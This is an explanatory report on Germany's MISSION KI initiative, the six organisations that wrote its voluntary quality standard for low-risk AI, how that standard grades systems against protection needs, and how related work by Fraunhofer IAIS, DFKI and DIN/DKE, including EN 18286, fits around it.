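# The partners of MISSION KI and the division of AI testing in Germany

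## What MISSION KI was and who took part

MISSION KI was a German federal initiative for artificial intelligence and the data economy. Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, acatech, led it from May 2023 to December 2025, and the federal digital ministry funded it with €32.5 million, according to acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*. Part of the work was a voluntary quality standard for AI systems that the European Union's AI Act does not treat as high-risk. Six organisations from testing, standardisation, research, auditing and consulting formed a consortium to write it. In two cases, one member had helped to found another.

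Volker Wissing, then federal minister for digital affairs and transport, launched MISSION KI on 15 May 2023 as the Nationale Initiative zur KI-basierten Transformation in die Datenökonomie (NITD). The shorter name was in use by November. In the launch release, idw's *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*, the government put the funding at around €32 million, set the end of 2025 as the target, and counted the initiative among the "Hebelprojekte" (lever projects) of its digital strategy. The plan was for a neutral body to coordinate existing efforts, with help from the more than 100 members of acatech's senate. Since many of those senators come from technology companies and their associations, "neutral" can only mean that acatech does not itself compete for testing contracts.

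The quality standard was one of MISSION KI's three strands. The second linked data spaces, shared infrastructures where companies exchange data without giving up control of it. The third helped founders and start-ups turn research into products. The €32.5 million covered the whole project, and acatech's project page has no breakdown, so the cost of the quality standard alone is unclear.

### Why the government wanted a voluntary scheme beside the AI Act

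The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before they sell it. These systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices or lifts. Some systems below the high-risk threshold have transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The remaining systems, including most everyday business software that uses AI, have hardly any duties under the Act. The MISSION KI quality standard covers all systems below the high-risk threshold, under the term "low-risk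 AI".

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. DEKRA, a large German testing and certification company, declared in June 2026 that it was lobbying on this proposal and on the EU institutions' negotiations over it (Lobbyregister, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). A provider planning in December 2026 therefore cannot rely on the 2024 dates and needs to check the regulation as amended.

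The case for a voluntary scheme rested on how little the AI Act requires of applications that are not high-risk. *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), published by the technology association VDE, stated that the Act regulates high-risk applications very specifically, while other applications face only a transparency obligation. In fact, many of them do not face even that. Buyers therefore had no common standard for judging these products, and careful providers had no recognised way to show the care they had taken. VDE expected a seal of approval to set minimum requirements and market standards where the law set almost none.

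Wissing had a further motive for supporting a voluntary label. In the launch release, he spoke of fighting technology bans at EU level and of wanting clear rules that leave room for innovation. The label suited that position because it was meant to build trust in "AI made in Germany" without creating a new legal duty. Several of the organisations that made the argument alongside him sell tests, certificates or advice, and would gain work from a label that customers came to expect. Their interest does not make the gap any less real, but it is a reason to read the promises of 2023 with some caution. In Berlin in November 2025, the partners presented their result, a quality standard with a digital testing portal. VDE's announcement, *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), does not mention a label.

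### Standards, tests, certificates and accreditation

Bicycle helmets show the difference between a formal standard and a specification. The European standards body CEN has adopted a standard for helmets, EN 1078, which sets, among other things, how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. Manufacturers, testers, consumer groups and authorities can all help draft such a standard, and agreement often takes years. If a few manufacturers build in a sensor that calls for help after a crash and want common rules for it by next season, they can write a specification, in Germany a DIN SPEC, within months, because they do not need everyone's consent.

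In a laboratory test, a technician drops the helmet on an anvil and measures the shock that reaches the dummy head inside. The measurement alone is no guarantee to the buyer. To issue a certificate, an independent body compares the test results with the requirements and confirms in writing that the model meets them. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, accredits laboratories and certification bodies by confirming that they are competent to do this work.

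Conformity assessment is the whole procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements. For many products, the manufacturer may carry it out alone. Where EU law requires an outside assessor, the manufacturer must use a notified body, which a member state has designated for the task.

VDE described the MISSION KI quality standard as an "independently executable testing procedure", meaning that a company can work through the assessment by itself and obtain a test report at the end. The report can be useful evidence in talks with a customer or an investor, but it is not a certificate. Despite its name, the quality standard is not a formal standard, because no recognised standards body adopted it.

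### The six members of the consortium

The ministry and acatech presented the consortium in Mainz on 24 November 2023. The six members listed in acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) are the AI Quality & Testing Hub (AIQ), CertifAI, Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and VDE. Three days later, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) called the group an "Angebotspartnerschaft" (bidding partnership). The term suggests that the six made a joint offer and did the work on commission, while acatech was in charge of the whole initiative. None of the announcements includes the contract or shows how the money was divided.

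VDE is the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. It was founded in 1893 and has members instead of owners. Its network includes around 1,500 companies and more than 100,000 honorary experts. VDE describes itself as the only organisation in the world that combines science, standardisation, testing, certification and application consulting. The consortium drew on more than one of these areas.

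AIQ is much younger and smaller. The State of Hesse and VDE founded it as a limited company in December 2022 to promote the quality of AI systems and make that quality verifiable (VDE, 2023). Its tasks were training, consulting and developing test tools. For Hesse, it was also part of an industrial policy to turn "AI made in Hessen" into a trademark.

PwC Germany is an auditing, tax and consulting firm with revenue of €3.1 billion in the year to June 2025. It belongs to the international PwC network, which was formed by a merger in 1998. A holding company, PwC Deutschland Holding AG, directly owns 99% of the German firm, and a partnership, Konsortium PwC Deutschland, owns the remaining 1%, according to the annual report, PwC Germany (2025).

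CertifAI began as a joint venture for testing and certifying AI products. DEKRA, PwC Germany and the city of Hamburg founded it at the end of 2022, with Hamburg investing through its start-up fund, Innovationsstarter Fonds Hamburg (DEKRA, *Jan Zawadzki to be appointed new CTO at CertifAI*). The competition authorities had cleared the venture by June 2023, according to *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023) by CMS, the law firm that advised DEKRA. In DEKRA's interview *Reliable AI will revolutionize the automotive industry*, CertifAI's technology chief, Jan Zawadzki, said the company's part in MISSION KI was to join an expert group "defining the testing criteria" for a future seal.

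Fraunhofer IAIS, the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems near Bonn, was the research member. It had about 350 staff in 2023 and belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied-research organisation founded in 1949.

Five of Germany's technical inspection companies (TÜV Süd, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen) founded TÜV AI.Lab as an independent joint venture in October 2023, only a month before the announcement in Mainz. The lab turns legal requirements for AI into measurable criteria and test methods, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a profile published by EUSAiR, a European project in which the lab is a partner.

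AIQ, CertifAI and TÜV AI.Lab, half of the consortium, were about a year old or younger when the minister introduced it. They could hardly have had long records of their own in AI testing, so acatech's description of "renowned standardisation and testing organisations" fits their founders better than them.

### Shared owners and the missing sixth name

Some partners had founded others, so the six partners represented fewer than six separate interests. VDE had co-founded AIQ, and both were in the consortium. The same was true of PwC Germany and CertifAI, which also had a personal link. Hendrik Reese led the MISSION KI project at PwC, and PwC's *Hendrik Reese* lists him as a member of CertifAI's board. It is not improper for a founder to bring an organisation it founded into a project, and neither the ministry nor VDE hid the AIQ connection. But VDE's praise of AIQ is not an outside opinion,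 which matters when weighing the partners' accounts of each other's work.

CertifAI's ownership changed while the project was running. PwC, also a consortium member, held 48.7% of the company on 30 June 2024, according to the shareholdings list in PwC Germany (2024). On 30 June 2025 it held 100%, and PwC Germany reported equity of about €1.5 million and a loss of €566,000 for CertifAI. DEKRA and the Hamburg fund must have given up their shares between those dates.

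An earlier version of the project page, acatech's *MISSION KI*, had announced partnerships with "TÜV, VDE and DEKRA". VDE then joined directly and the TÜV companies joined through their lab, but DEKRA's only visible connection to the project was its share in CertifAI. That connection ended when PwC became CertifAI's sole owner.

In November 2025, five months after the date of those accounts, VDE named itself, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, AIQ and Fraunhofer IAIS as the organisations that had developed the standard. The sixth organisation, CertifAI, was now also missing. VDE gave no reason for the omission, and no public explanation has appeared elsewhere. PwC, as CertifAI's sole owner, may have taken over its share of the work, making a separate credit redundant. Or CertifAI may have dropped out before it had contributed much.

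The accounts of June 2025 are the last firm evidence about CertifAI, which at that point existed, was losing money and belonged to PwC. Robert Kilian, whom DEKRA had introduced as CertifAI's chief executive, was chief legal officer at another company, Noxtua, by June 2026, when the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) announced Kilian's appointment to an advisory forum of the European Commission. This is equally consistent with CertifAI winding down and with an ordinary job move. Fraunhofer IAIS's undated page *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still lists CertifAI among the partners, but it describes the standard as work in progress and probably predates the change.

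### Centres, contractors and standards bodies

Other organisations took part in MISSION KI without belonging to the consortium, though they may also be called partners. The best-known is DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit company founded in 1988 with public and private shareholders. The launch plan of May 2023 provided for one quality and innovation centre (IQZ), where companies could try out AI tests and the public could see AI at work. By November, two centres were planned. The centre in Kaiserslautern, where DFKI has its headquarters, was a cooperation with DFKI and was meant for founders and companies that wanted to move AI from research into use. The centre in Berlin was for people who wanted to learn about AI and discuss its limits. At the time, acatech named no host for the Berlin centre.

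DFKI provided rooms, and in the same announcement its managing director in Kaiserslautern, Andreas Dengel, also promised to contribute experience to "systematic methods for quality assurance" together with the partners. This statement of intent did not make DFKI a seventh member.

According to Fraunhofer ISST, a sister institute of IAIS, MISSION KI commissioned a different consortium for its data-space work, made up of Innovations- und Digitalagentur (ida), Think-it and Nexyo. These three companies were to adapt the technical design of an existing mobility data space to the needs of the media industry. A company can therefore be a MISSION KI partner without having worked on the quality standard.

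DIN, the German standards institute, and DKE, the commission responsible for electrotechnical standards, are in neither the November 2023 list nor the November 2025 list. DKE was closely linked to MISSION KI through a participant, VDE, which runs DKE as a joint body of DIN and VDE. DIN's connection is more distant: its *Certified AI* describes a separate project on test criteria for AI under KI.NRW, the AI initiative of North Rhine-Westphalia, and Fraunhofer IAIS referred readers of its MISSION KI release to that project. Ideas could pass through both connections, but neither amounts to membership, and VDE's signature on the quality standard does not make it a DKE document.

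## How the partners' methods were combined in the quality standard

The quality standard consists of a catalogue of items to grade and a procedure for grading them. The consortium drew mainly on three existing documents for the catalogue: VDE SPEC 90012, VDE's specification for describing how trustworthy an AI system is; the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS; and AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services. AIC4 comes from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, which was not a consortium member. acatech names all three documents in its entry for the standard in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools, whose contents the OECD does not vet.

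The entry does not trace individual criteria to a source, but comparing the documents reveals a good deal about where they came from. The named sources include no earlier work by PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, AIQ or CertifAI, though these organisations may have done much of the drafting.

### A tree from VDE and a threshold from Fraunhofer

The catalogue takes its structure from the VCIO method (values, criteria, indicators and observables) in VDE SPEC 90012. Assessors cannot inspect a product for transparency directly, so the method breaks that value into criteria, such as how well people can understand the system. They usually cannot observe criteria directly either, so each criterion has indicators, which in the specification are questions about the product. The observables are the possible answers, and each has a grade.

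*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), the text of VDE SPEC 90012, credits the VCIO method to a 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group. It also repeats that group's caution that the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones. Someone has to decide which questions stand for a value, and a different group might choose different questions.

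Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the specification, and VDE led the project and wrote the text. Of the 17 other experts in the project group, ten came from companies: four from BASF, three from Siemens, two from SAP and one from TÜV Süd. Most of the rest worked at universities and research institutes. Large industrial groups thus helped to design the specification for products that need "a particularly demanding level of trust", but it became a basis for a standard that acatech aims at start-ups and small firms.

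VDE (2022) reported that Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project at VDE, used the energy labels on household appliances as the model. A product would receive a grade from A to G for each value, so buyers could quickly see that one product did better on privacy and another on transparency. Like an energy label, VDE SPEC 90012 has no pass mark. Its grades don't depend on the risk a product poses, and companies, users or public authorities set any minimum level.

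The quality standard has a pass mark, which rises with the harm a failure could do. This part probably came from Fraunhofer IAIS, whose *AI Assessment Catalog* contains a protection requirements analysis followed by a risk analysis. The catalogue is intended as a guide to finding AI-specific risks and turning abstract quality standards into criteria for a particular application. When the consortium started, Maximilian Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the catalogue, which companies had already tried out, would be one basis for the new test procedures. The pass mark is set on a scale from VDE's method, which graded answers but had no pass mark of its own.

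It is harder to tell how much AIC4 contributed. André Meyer-Vitali, a researcher at DFKI, counts it among the important sources in a survey of AI standards (Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*). The likeliest sign of its influence is the dimension of AI-specific cybersecurity, since this is the BSI's field and VDE SPEC 90012 has no separate value for it. But the IAIS catalogue also has a security dimension, so the evidence is weak.

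### The six quality dimensions

acatech's entry divides the six quality dimensions into 15 criteria. The two right-hand columns give the closest counterparts in the older documents.

| Quality dimension | Criteria | VDE SPEC 90012 | IAIS catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Reliability | Reliability |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks | No separate value | Safety and security |
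| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; personal data; proprietary data; data access | Privacy | Data protection |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation | Fairness | Fairness |
| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability and interpretability; external communication | Transparency | Transparency |
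| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision | Part of accountability | Autonomy and control |

The quality standard's dimensions match those of the IAIS catalogue almost one to one. A shared source may partly explain this, since acatech traces the dimensions to the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Two of the seven requirements in those guidelines, accountability and the well-being of society and the environment, have no dimension of their own in the quality standard. VDE SPEC 90012 also graded working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability, but neither is among the quality standard's 15 criteria. A good result under the quality standard is therefore no evidence about a system's energy use or the pay of the people who labelled its training data.

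### From the use case to the report

The provider first describes the use case: what the system is for, its main components and interfaces, and the setting in which it will run. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds data management and the system's limits to this description. The later steps all depend on the description, because the provider assesses one system in one use rather than a language model on its own.

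The provider then carries out a protection needs analysis (Schutzbedarfsanalyse) to work out what damage or disadvantage could follow if the system did not work as intended. The provider typically rates the need behind each requirement as high, moderate or low. Reliability always stays in the assessment. The provider may set aside other dimensions, wholly or in part, only under conditions the analysis defines.

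The provider then grades each observable in the catalogue from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means that the system does not meet the requirement. The grade depends on which analyses the provider has carried out, which measures are in place and, where relevant, whether someone has explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

Each grade needs evidence. Some is paperwork, such as a record of where the training data came from, and some has to come from technical tests. For reliability, VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026) describes comparing a system's outputs with known correct answers and checking whether it still works when the input is slightly altered or incomplete. If the system cannot produce a sensible result, it should stop in a controlled way and inform the user. For data quality, one method is to have several people label the same item.

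An outside body may check the result, but this step is optional. With or without it, the provider compares the combined rating for each criterion with the level required for the protection need. A high need requires an A. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its required level. An older passage in acatech's entry describes a comparison for each dimension as a whole, which would let a strong criterion make up for a weak one. The newer text, which covers the November 2025 version, describes a comparison for each criterion.

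The provider records the outcome in a report, for which the standard includes a template. The result holds only for the assessed version of the system. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, if the provider significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions change so much that the evidence no longer applies, for example because the incoming data have drifted from the test data. The rule on modifications could burden a small firm whose product runs on another company's language model, because the firm has little control over when that model changes and a large enough change would require a new assessment.

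### A worked example: distributing electric power

acatech illustrates the protection needs analysis with an AI system that optimises the distribution of electric power. The example needs one qualification. Under the AI Act, a system that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity is high-risk and so falls outside the quality standard. Suppose, then, that the software only proposes cheaper ways to share the load between substations, that an engineer approves each proposal, and that separate equipment protects the grid.

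Non-discrimination matters little here because the system works with technical parameters such as load and line capacity and does not rank or profile people. Operators and regulators must, however, be able to find out why the system distributed power as it did. The provider therefore rates the need for transparency as high and may be able to leave out much of the non-discrimination assessment. That choice depends on the description of the use case. If the same software also decided which districts lost power first in a shortage, purely technical parameters could still put some residents at a disadvantage, and the provider would have to rate the need for non-discrimination again.

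Explainability and interpretability is one of the criteria under transparency. VDE SPEC 90012 has a matching indicator for the system's degree of explainability, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt give seven possible levels, from A to G. For an A, an interface must give details of the decision-making process, and people must be able to follow the system's entire reasoning to every possible outcome. For a B, they need only be able to understand the reasons for a single output. At C, users can extract the most relevant factors through the interface and get a rough picture of how they interact. At D, only experts can understand the explanations, and only afterwards. The lowest level, G, is for a system that nobody knows how to interpret.

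The quality standard has four grades instead of seven, so its wording must differ, and the grades in this example are illustrative. If the provider uses a compact set of rules that an engineer can read from end to end, the system earns an A for explainability. It passes if it also reaches the required level on every other criterion. If the provider replaces the rules with a neural network that saves more money, the interface still shows the engineer who has to approve each distribution why the network produced it, but nobody can follow the network's logic as a whole. This is a B on VDE's scale, and the system fails if the protection need is high.

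However, a criterion normally has several indicators, so the outcome depends on how the provider combines them. acatech's entry mentions an aggregated rating but does not give the formula. VDE SPEC 90012 converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and the assessor takes the rounded average. The specification groups explainability with three other indicators, which cover the choice of model, the user interface and the explanations for people affected. One B and three As average 0.25, which ordinary rounding turns into an A, so the neural network would pass after all. Two Bs and two As average 0.5, which rounds to a B, so the system would fail. If the weakest grade decided the result, it would fail in both cases.

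VDE SPEC 90012 limits the effect of averaging in two ways. Some indicators are necessary conditions, and a G on any one gives the whole criterion a G. If a product contains several models or datasets, the weakest one sets the grade for the indicator. Anyone who receives a MISSION KI report should check which rule produced its ratings, because an A for a criterion does not necessarily mean an A on every indicator.

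### The testing portal and the missing pilot results

The testing portal leads a provider through these steps, stores the documentation and gives access to technical assessment tools. The software is open source and available on GitHub, so others can inspect it, adapt it and keep it running now that the project's funding has ended. acatech's entry does not name the individual tools or the partner that built the portal. Such tools can measure accuracy or robustness to disturbed input, but they are less useful for questions such as whether an engineer under time pressure reads the explanation on the screen.

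Trials were part of the plan from the start, and acatech wanted the Kaiserslautern centre to run them on real applications. DFKI, which operated the centre, lists the training of therapists in psychotherapeutic outpatient clinics among its applications, but gives no grades or test results for it. The quality standard's entry in the OECD catalogue lists no use cases and doesn't say how many systems have been assessed, how many failed or how many working days an assessment takes. The number of working days would matter most to a small firm, since low cost is the main argument for the approach.

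### From a seal to a self-assessment

According to the German text of VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025), a provider now receives a "strukturierten Qualitätsnachweis" (structured proof of quality) instead of the seal that VDE announced in 2023. acatech's entry still describes both stages of the plan. In the older part, internal or external auditors test the application, and a pass "confirms that the AI application fulfills the necessary quality standards". In the newer part, the provider assesses itself, outside validation is optional, and a pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate. The newer wording is much more modest and more accurate for a procedure that a company can complete alone.

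In its announcement, VDE gave no reason for the change. One likely explanation is that a seal needs a permanent owner to award it, pursue companies that misuse it and withdraw it when a product no longer qualifies, and MISSION KI was due to end a month after the presentation. Another is cost, because outside testers would have to be paid and the intended users were firms with little money to spare.

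TÜV SÜD, one of the companies behind TÜV AI.Lab, has nevertheless introduced its own third-party mark for low-risk AI. Its test programmes vary with the application and cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. The company gives the example of a fleet of mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory. Unlike the 2023 seal, which was meant to be shared, this mark belongs to a single testing company.

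### What a pass proves

A pass comes from a plausibility check and indicates that the provider's documented measures look appropriate for the protection needs the provider has identified. It does not quantify the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once those measures are in place. The power company in the example could receive As throughout its report and still have no estimate of how often the software will propose a bad distribution, or what that would cost.

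In its marketing, VDE says the standard helps companies demonstrate "the safety and reliability" of their systems and reduces manufacturers' liability risks. VDE also sells help with the assessments. A careful record of tests and decisions may well be useful to a manufacturer in a dispute, but its value would depend on the evidence in it, and a final "pass" adds little.

VDE presents the standard as a source of uniform criteria for comparing AI products in tenders, but the grade a product needs to pass depends on its protection need. Two chatbots can both pass on transparency even if one earned an A against a high need and the other a weaker grade against a low one. Under VDE SPEC 90012, grades did not depend on risk, so a buyer could have compared the two directly. The consortium gave up some of that comparability in return for a clear yes or no. Public buyers can recover much of it by reading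 the whole report, looking first at the protection needs and then at the individual grades.

The argument for letting providers assess their own systems is mostly about money. In VDE's announcement, Nora Dörr, who led the project there, pointed to the limited staff and budgets of start-ups and small firms. A procedure these firms can follow alone at least gets them to write down what their system is for and where it could do harm, which many would otherwise never do. Research on outside verification partly supports this approach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) accepts that not every AI tool needs an independent check and that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. The paper cites a survey whose respondents found independent verification useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm could be severe or hard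 to reverse, or where existing oversight falls short. Most low-risk AI should fall outside these cases.

The same company describes the use case, rates the protection need, chooses the evidence and awards the grades. A provider that misses an A grade can improve the system, or it can lower its rating of the protection need to moderate. No one else will notice the lowered rating unless the provider has invited an outside validator.

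Concrete observables limit this freedom more in some places than in others. One question in VDE SPEC 90012 is whether structured datasheets document the origin of the data, and two honest assessors should agree on the answer. Another grade depends on whether the intended user understands the system's actions "with no effort" or "with little effort", which leaves an optimistic provider plenty of room to choose the better grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of the leading AI companies, proposes measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That measure would also suit this standard. The partners could give one finished file to several assessors and publish how far their grades differed.

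Such doubts hardly matter for an internal scheduling tool, where self-assessment seems a reasonable trade-off. They matter more when a customer relies on the report for a system it cannot inspect, and most when the protection need is high. The consortium made outside validation optional in all cases, although it could have required it only for systems with a high protection need, which the protection needs analysis already identifies.

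## What Fraunhofer IAIS, DFKI and DIN/DKE contribute

Fraunhofer IAIS brought a finished assessment method to MISSION KI, and DFKI took on trials in medicine and advice for small firms. DIN and DKE were not in the consortium, but they organise Germany's part in writing formal standards, which can have a legal effect that MISSION KI's quality standard lacks.

### The IAIS assessment catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS first published its AI assessment catalogue in 2021, for developers who want to build trustworthy systems and for testers who examine them. The catalogue runs to more than 160 pages, according to Fraunhofer IAIS (2024). *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of criteria at over 200, across six dimensions.

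An assessor begins with a profile of the system's purpose, parts and operating conditions. For each dimension, the assessor then estimates how much harm a failure could do. If the possible harm is low, a short justification is enough. Otherwise the assessor looks for specific risks, sets a target for each and chooses criteria that would show whether the system meets it. The developer documents the measures against each risk, whether they concern the data, the model, the surrounding software or daily operation. The assessor then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first in each dimension and then for the whole system.

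For software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, the possible harm under fairness is high, because a missed tumour can be fatal. If most of the training images came from patients with light skin, the software may miss more tumours on dark skin. The developer could aim for a difference of no more than two percentage points in the share of missed tumours between the two groups. To meet that target, the developer might add images, retrain the model, test each group separately and check the figures again after release. If a gap of one and a half points remains, the system meets the target, but the assessor still has to explain why that gap is acceptable.

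The overall judgement comes last because the dimensions can conflict. For example, the developer has to record patients' skin types to run the fairness test, but storing this extra health data is a drawback for data protection.

This method produces a reasoned argument, and two competent assessors may reach different verdicts from the same file. Fink and colleagues consider a system trustworthy only if it has suitable measures in all six dimensions, but they let each company decide how much risk to accept. The quality standard's fixed grades and pass marks gave companies less freedom to make that decision.

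Fraunhofer IAIS describes itself as the scientific partner of MISSION KI. The catalogue is its only clearly documented contribution, because the institute says it developed the standard jointly with the other five members and doesn't specify its own tasks. It provides the catalogue free of charge and offers related services, such as assessing clients' systems, developing test requirements for their field and setting up the IT for testing labs. Clients who order an assessment receive a scientific evaluation report, not a certificate.

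### ZERTIFIZIERTE KI and the new edition

IAIS developed the catalogue further in a separate project, ZERTIFIZIERTE KI (certified AI), under North Rhine-Westphalia's AI initiative KI.NRW. The partners presented their results in Bonn on 7 December 2026, a year after MISSION KI ended. IAIS led the project. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) lists the other partners as DIN, the BSI and three universities: Bonn for computer science and ethics, RWTH Aachen for economics and Cologne for law.

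The project group worked out a uniform way to specify what a tester is testing. This is easy to get wrong with AI because the same language model behaves differently when the prompt, database or filter around it changes. Two testers who draw the system's boundary in different places may therefore get different results for what looks like one product.

The group also built a test platform and prototype tools for testing models and data, and tried them with companies from several industries. Fabian Malms, who led the project at IAIS, concluded that companies can demonstrate trustworthiness on real systems as well as on paper, and called the results a foundation for future testing labs.

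BITMARCK, an IT provider for Germany's statutory health insurers, is one of the companies that worked with the institute. Many firms build, release and monitor their models using a routine known as machine learning operations (MLOps), but Fink and colleagues argue that it does not sufficiently address trustworthiness and legal compliance. They add documents to the routine, including a profile of the system, a datasheet on its data, a catalogue of metrics and records of important decisions. BITMARCK built the extended routine into its own model of the AI life cycle and introduced it in its projects. An outside evaluation would be stronger evidence than this account, which a BITMARCK employee co-wrote.

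The new edition of the catalogue, published at the end of the project, draws on the company trials and shows in detail how the dimensions and criteria relate to the requirements of the AI Act. A developer of a high-risk system can therefore use the same tests and documents for both the catalogue and the Act, although following the catalogue does not by itself prove compliance with the Act. The quality standard had appeared 13 months earlier, so the consortium could not use the new edition when writing it. Making the two match would require updating the quality standard.

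Maximilian Poretschkin, who heads the AI assurance department at IAIS, said in the same announcement that systems that plan and act on their own pose new problems for testers. Such a system can call other software and choose its next step based on the result, so testing its model and data covers only part of its behaviour. Poretschkin considers the project's results a good starting point for testing these systems.

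### DFKI's medical trials and advice centre

DFKI's work for MISSION KI was a federally funded project called TrustifAI. (TRUSTIFAI, in capitals, is a separate certification offer promoted in TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).) DFKI's project page, *TrustifAI*, lists three areas of work: developing quality criteria and test methods, trying them out in medicine and health care, and running the innovation and quality centre (IQZ) in Kaiserslautern. DFKI wanted developers to be able to check quality while they were still building the software.

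Three of the five trial applications concern diagnosis or treatment. One detects skin cancer in magnified skin images, a second uses medical video to identify risks before a patient is intubated for surgery, and a third supports decisions on tumour treatment. Of the other two, one forecasts demand for ambulances and the other trains therapists.

Software for diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The three clinical applications are therefore probably high-risk, which puts them outside the scope of the quality standard. DFKI intended its criteria particularly for high-risk applications, and developing test methods on them is reasonable because the hardest cases reveal the most faults. But even a good result in tumour treatment would be weak evidence that a small firm can assess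 an ordinary office tool quickly and cheaply. DFKI's project page has no results for any of the five applications.

The IQZ advised founders and small and medium-sized firms, again with a focus on medicine. According to DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern*, the centre's staff introduced firms to open-source testing tools, helped them choose among these and showed them how to build quality checks into development. They also helped firms work out their product's risk class under the AI Act, which a firm needs to know before it uses the quality standard. The centre also held lectures, workshops and networking events.

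It is unclear whether the centre continued after 2025. DFKI's page still describes the services in the present tense, but it is undated and its English text contains unfinished wording such as "hub/point of contact", so it is poor evidence of what the centre does today.

### How DIN and DKE turn German positions into standards

DIN represents Germany in the European standards body CEN and in its international counterpart, ISO. DKE does the same in CENELEC and the IEC, which cover electrical engineering and electronics. DIN would therefore handle a standard on how a company manages its AI development, while DKE would handle one on electrical medical equipment.

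Much of AI falls into both fields, so ISO and the IEC have a joint AI committee, and CEN and CENELEC set up their own, JTC 21, in June 2021. DIN and DKE have also worked together on a German roadmap that identifies where AI standards are missing.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that German experts who want to work in JTC 21 have to apply through their national standards body. A German mirror committee follows the European work. Its members may come from companies, research institutes, public authorities or consumer groups. They discuss each draft, agree on a German position and send delegates to argue for it in the European working group. Even if Germany loses the vote, DIN has to publish the European standard as a German standard and withdraw any national standard that contradicts it.

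### DIN EN 18286 as an example

EN 18286 is a standard for how organisations that provide AI systems, primarily high-risk ones, manage quality. It covers how a company works, whereas the MISSION KI quality standard grades one system in one use. The German draft, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has clauses on management responsibilities, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It also has a clause on ecological sustainability, which the MISSION KI consortium left out.

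An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but it is built around an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so JTC 21 wrote a European text and added an annex on how it relates to ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN sent the draft to its members in October 2025, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In Germany, a DIN working group on foundational standards and conformity was responsible for it. The catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions no DKE committee. DIN published the German version on 20 February 2026 and took public comments until 20 April. The formal European vote closed on 11 June, according to the record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That was less than eight weeks after the German comment period ended, so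 late German comments can have had little influence on the text.

Germany was also involved through the standard's convenor, who leads the drafting group. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Christian Grafenauer, a German expert, in that role. A convenor has to find agreement among all the countries involved, so Grafenauer's role does not show that German positions prevailed.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert gives both dates). It was the first standard in support of the AI Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and came five years after the founding of JTC 21. The MISSION KI consortium needed about two years for its quality standard. Providers should work from the final text, EN 18286:2026, because the German draft of spring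 2026 is out of date.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested from one of the recognised standards bodies. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, if a company follows the standard, authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This is called the "presumption of conformity". The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show that its product complies with the law in another way.

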